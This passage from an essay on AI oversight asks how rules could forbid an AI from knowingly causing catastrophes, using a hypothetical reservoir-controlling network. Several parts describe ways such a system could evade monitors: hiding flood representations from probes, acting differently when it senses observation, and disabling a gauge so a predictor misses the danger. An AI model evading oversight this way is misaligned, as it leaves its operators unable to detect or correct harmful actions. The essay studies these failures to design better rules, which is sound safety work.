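Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural test of intention, in which an observer guarantees an outcome and sees whether the agent changes what it does. The test works well in the video game CoinRun, where other researchers had trained an agent on levels with a coin at the far right. When they put the coin directly in front of the agent, it still went to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for going there.

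The test gave a less convincing result with GPT-4. A user asked it to translate French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, and it did. When the user added that he already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him, because it stopped helping once he would know how to make C-4 with or without its help.

Ward and colleagues suggest two other ways to understand this. GPT-4 may not have connected the instructions with C-4 until the user mentioned it, and the extra sentence changed what it believed. Or it may have known all along, and the sentence made it give more weight to avoiding harm. They prove that their behavioural test agrees with their definition based on the agent's own beliefs, but the proof applies only to an agent that chooses the best course of action however its environment changes, and changes course only when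 it gains by doing so. They think GPT-4 comes close enough for the test to be useful, though they admit it is unclear how far language models meet these conditions.

Replays of the reservoir have the same weakness. A message that the town will flood gives the network information, but it may also suggest that someone is watching. A network that had known about the flood all along might then keep the gate shut, and the counterfactual rule would clear it. Investigators could reduce this risk by delivering the evidence through the ordinary gauges and forecasts.

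### A probe's reading in place of belief

The probe rule gives a definite answer once someone has chosen a probe and a threshold. If the probe's reading for "the town will flood" was above 95% when the gate opened on the original afternoon, the release broke the rule, whatever the network told the engineer. Unlike replays, the probe also works fast enough for the gate to be stopped before it opens.

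But the rule repeats the probe's mistakes. It may forbid a release by a network that supposed there would be a flood only to check the town's defences. It also allows a release by a network that foresaw the flood in a form the probe can't detect, and developers who train a network to keep the reading low may be teaching it to represent floods in such a form.

There may be no suitable quantity to name. Smith and colleagues point out that a deception probe can generalise only if something consistent happens inside the model whenever it deceives, and the same is true of a flood probe. A network that searched through release schedules might flood towns without any one internal state that accompanies the floods, much as Dennett's chess program brought its queen out early without an instruction to do so. Smith and colleagues raise a similar possibility, though they don't think language models are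 likely to work in exactly this way.

Chalmers proposes a more ambitious tool, thought logging, which would record a system's most relevant propositional attitudes over time. With such a log, the rule could forbid opening the gate when the system judged that the town would flood, but not when it only supposed this. He describes thought logging as a long-term project on which at least partial progress should be possible.

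He also expects that researchers may have to replace everyday categories like belief with more precise ones. A safety rule could do this by defining "expecting a flood" as being in a certain state identifiable from the log, leaving open whether that state is a belief. The developers would still have to show that the definition covers the systems they are worried about, but they can test this.

### Leaving the system's mind out of it

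The predictor rule does not depend on what the system believes. On the original afternoon, the network had the gauge readings and the forecasts. If these would have led the predictor to expect a flood with at least 95% confidence, the release broke the rule, even if the network thought the release was safe.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give a reason for judging an agent by someone else's probabilities. A man drinks several beers, drives home and runs over a pedestrian. He may honestly have thought an accident was unlikely, but that doesn't excuse him. We also don't excuse a doctor who kills a patient with a heart condition by prescribing a drug whose warning he was too lazy to read. In such cases, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would measure blame using the probabilities the person should have had.

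Their measure of blame also compares an action with its alternatives. For an action $a$, an alternative $a'$ and a bad outcome $\varphi$, it starts from

$$\delta = \max\big(0,\ P(\varphi \mid a) - P(\varphi \mid a')\big)$$

They then reduce this figure if the alternative would have been more burdensome for the agent. Suppose a dam is failing, and the predictor gives a 97% chance of a flood if the gate opens and 95% if it stays shut. The predictor rule as worded forbids both options. But opening the gate raises the chance by only 2 percentage points, so a rule against raising it by, say, 50 points or more would allow either.

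The predictor rule forbids many actions that nobody would call knowing. October's release breaks it because the predictor would have compared the river with the wall, even if the network never did. Stich's engineer Oscar would also break the rule if the predictor could prove the theorem that nobody had proved before the explosion. So someone has to decide how capable the predictor should be. The example of the doctor suggests choosing one that does what a competent system in that job would do.

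Its more dangerous mistake is to allow catastrophes that the network foresees but the predictor doesn't. A network that understood rivers much better than the predictor could flood the town by an action the predictor would think safe. The network could also switch off a gauge before the water rose, so that neither of them had the reading. To prevent this, the rule could give the predictor any information the network could easily have obtained.

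If a network knows more than the predictor, the operators could let the predictor see the network's activations. The predictor wouldn't have to work out what they meant. If floods followed a certain pattern of activations 80% of the time, the predictor could put the chance of a flood at 80% when that pattern appeared, whether the pattern meant "flood" or only "high water". This predictor would be much like a flood probe, but nobody would have to claim that it measured a belief. It would still have trouble with kinds of catastrophe that the simulations left out.

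Smith and colleagues also consider giving up talk of mental states. Researchers could detect when a model says something false, whether or not the model believes it. They could also measure whether a model behaves differently when there are more obvious signs that it is being tested. Smith and colleagues suggest that this might be "a more fruitful direction", given how hard it is to detect deception directly. But they think it would make strategic deception difficult to consider at all, because calling a system deceptive already describes its beliefs and aims. The predictor rule has the same limitation. An inspector can use it to determine that a release was foreseeably dangerous, but not whether the network was careless or malicious, which the operators need to know to repair it.

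Other fields have useful rules that don't depend on anyone's state of mind. Laboratories that handle germs follow biosafety levels, which set precautions according to how dangerous a germ is, not what the scientists mean to do with it. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) proposes four similar levels for research on deceptive AI.

### Which rules each side could accept

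An interpretationist could accept the any-interpretation and all-interpretations rules as they stand, or apply them to quasi-beliefs if she doubts that networks have real ones. A representationalist could use the same rules while the evidence is incomplete. She would also require admissible interpretations to match the network's internal states, and she would expect further research to rule some of them out. If only one interpretation remained, the two rules would always give the same result.

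The counterfactual rule suits an interpretationist better, though she would want to ask many more than two questions. A representationalist would treat the answers only as evidence of knowledge, since Block's lookup machine could respond to a flood warning just as a system with knowledge would.

The positions are reversed for the probe rule. A representationalist could accept the probe's reading as a measure of belief if the state it detects met Herrmann and Levinstein's four requirements. An interpretationist might use the probe to help predict what the network will do, but would go by the network's behaviour if the two conflicted.

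Both could accept the predictor rule because it makes no claim about belief. But neither would think it means the same as the original standard, since careless systems also violate the predictor rule.

Operators could therefore forbid any release that breaks either the predictor rule or the any-interpretation rule. This would wrongly forbid everything that either rule wrongly forbids, but inspectors would have less to argue about. The August and October releases break the predictor rule, so the inspectors could condemn both without agreeing on whether the network knew. The May release doesn't break the predictor rule, and it doesn't break the any-interpretation rule either, because on all three interpretations the network didn't know about the flood. The inspectors would need to interpret the network only when it caused a catastrophe that the predictor had missed, for example because the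 network understood the river better than the predictor did.
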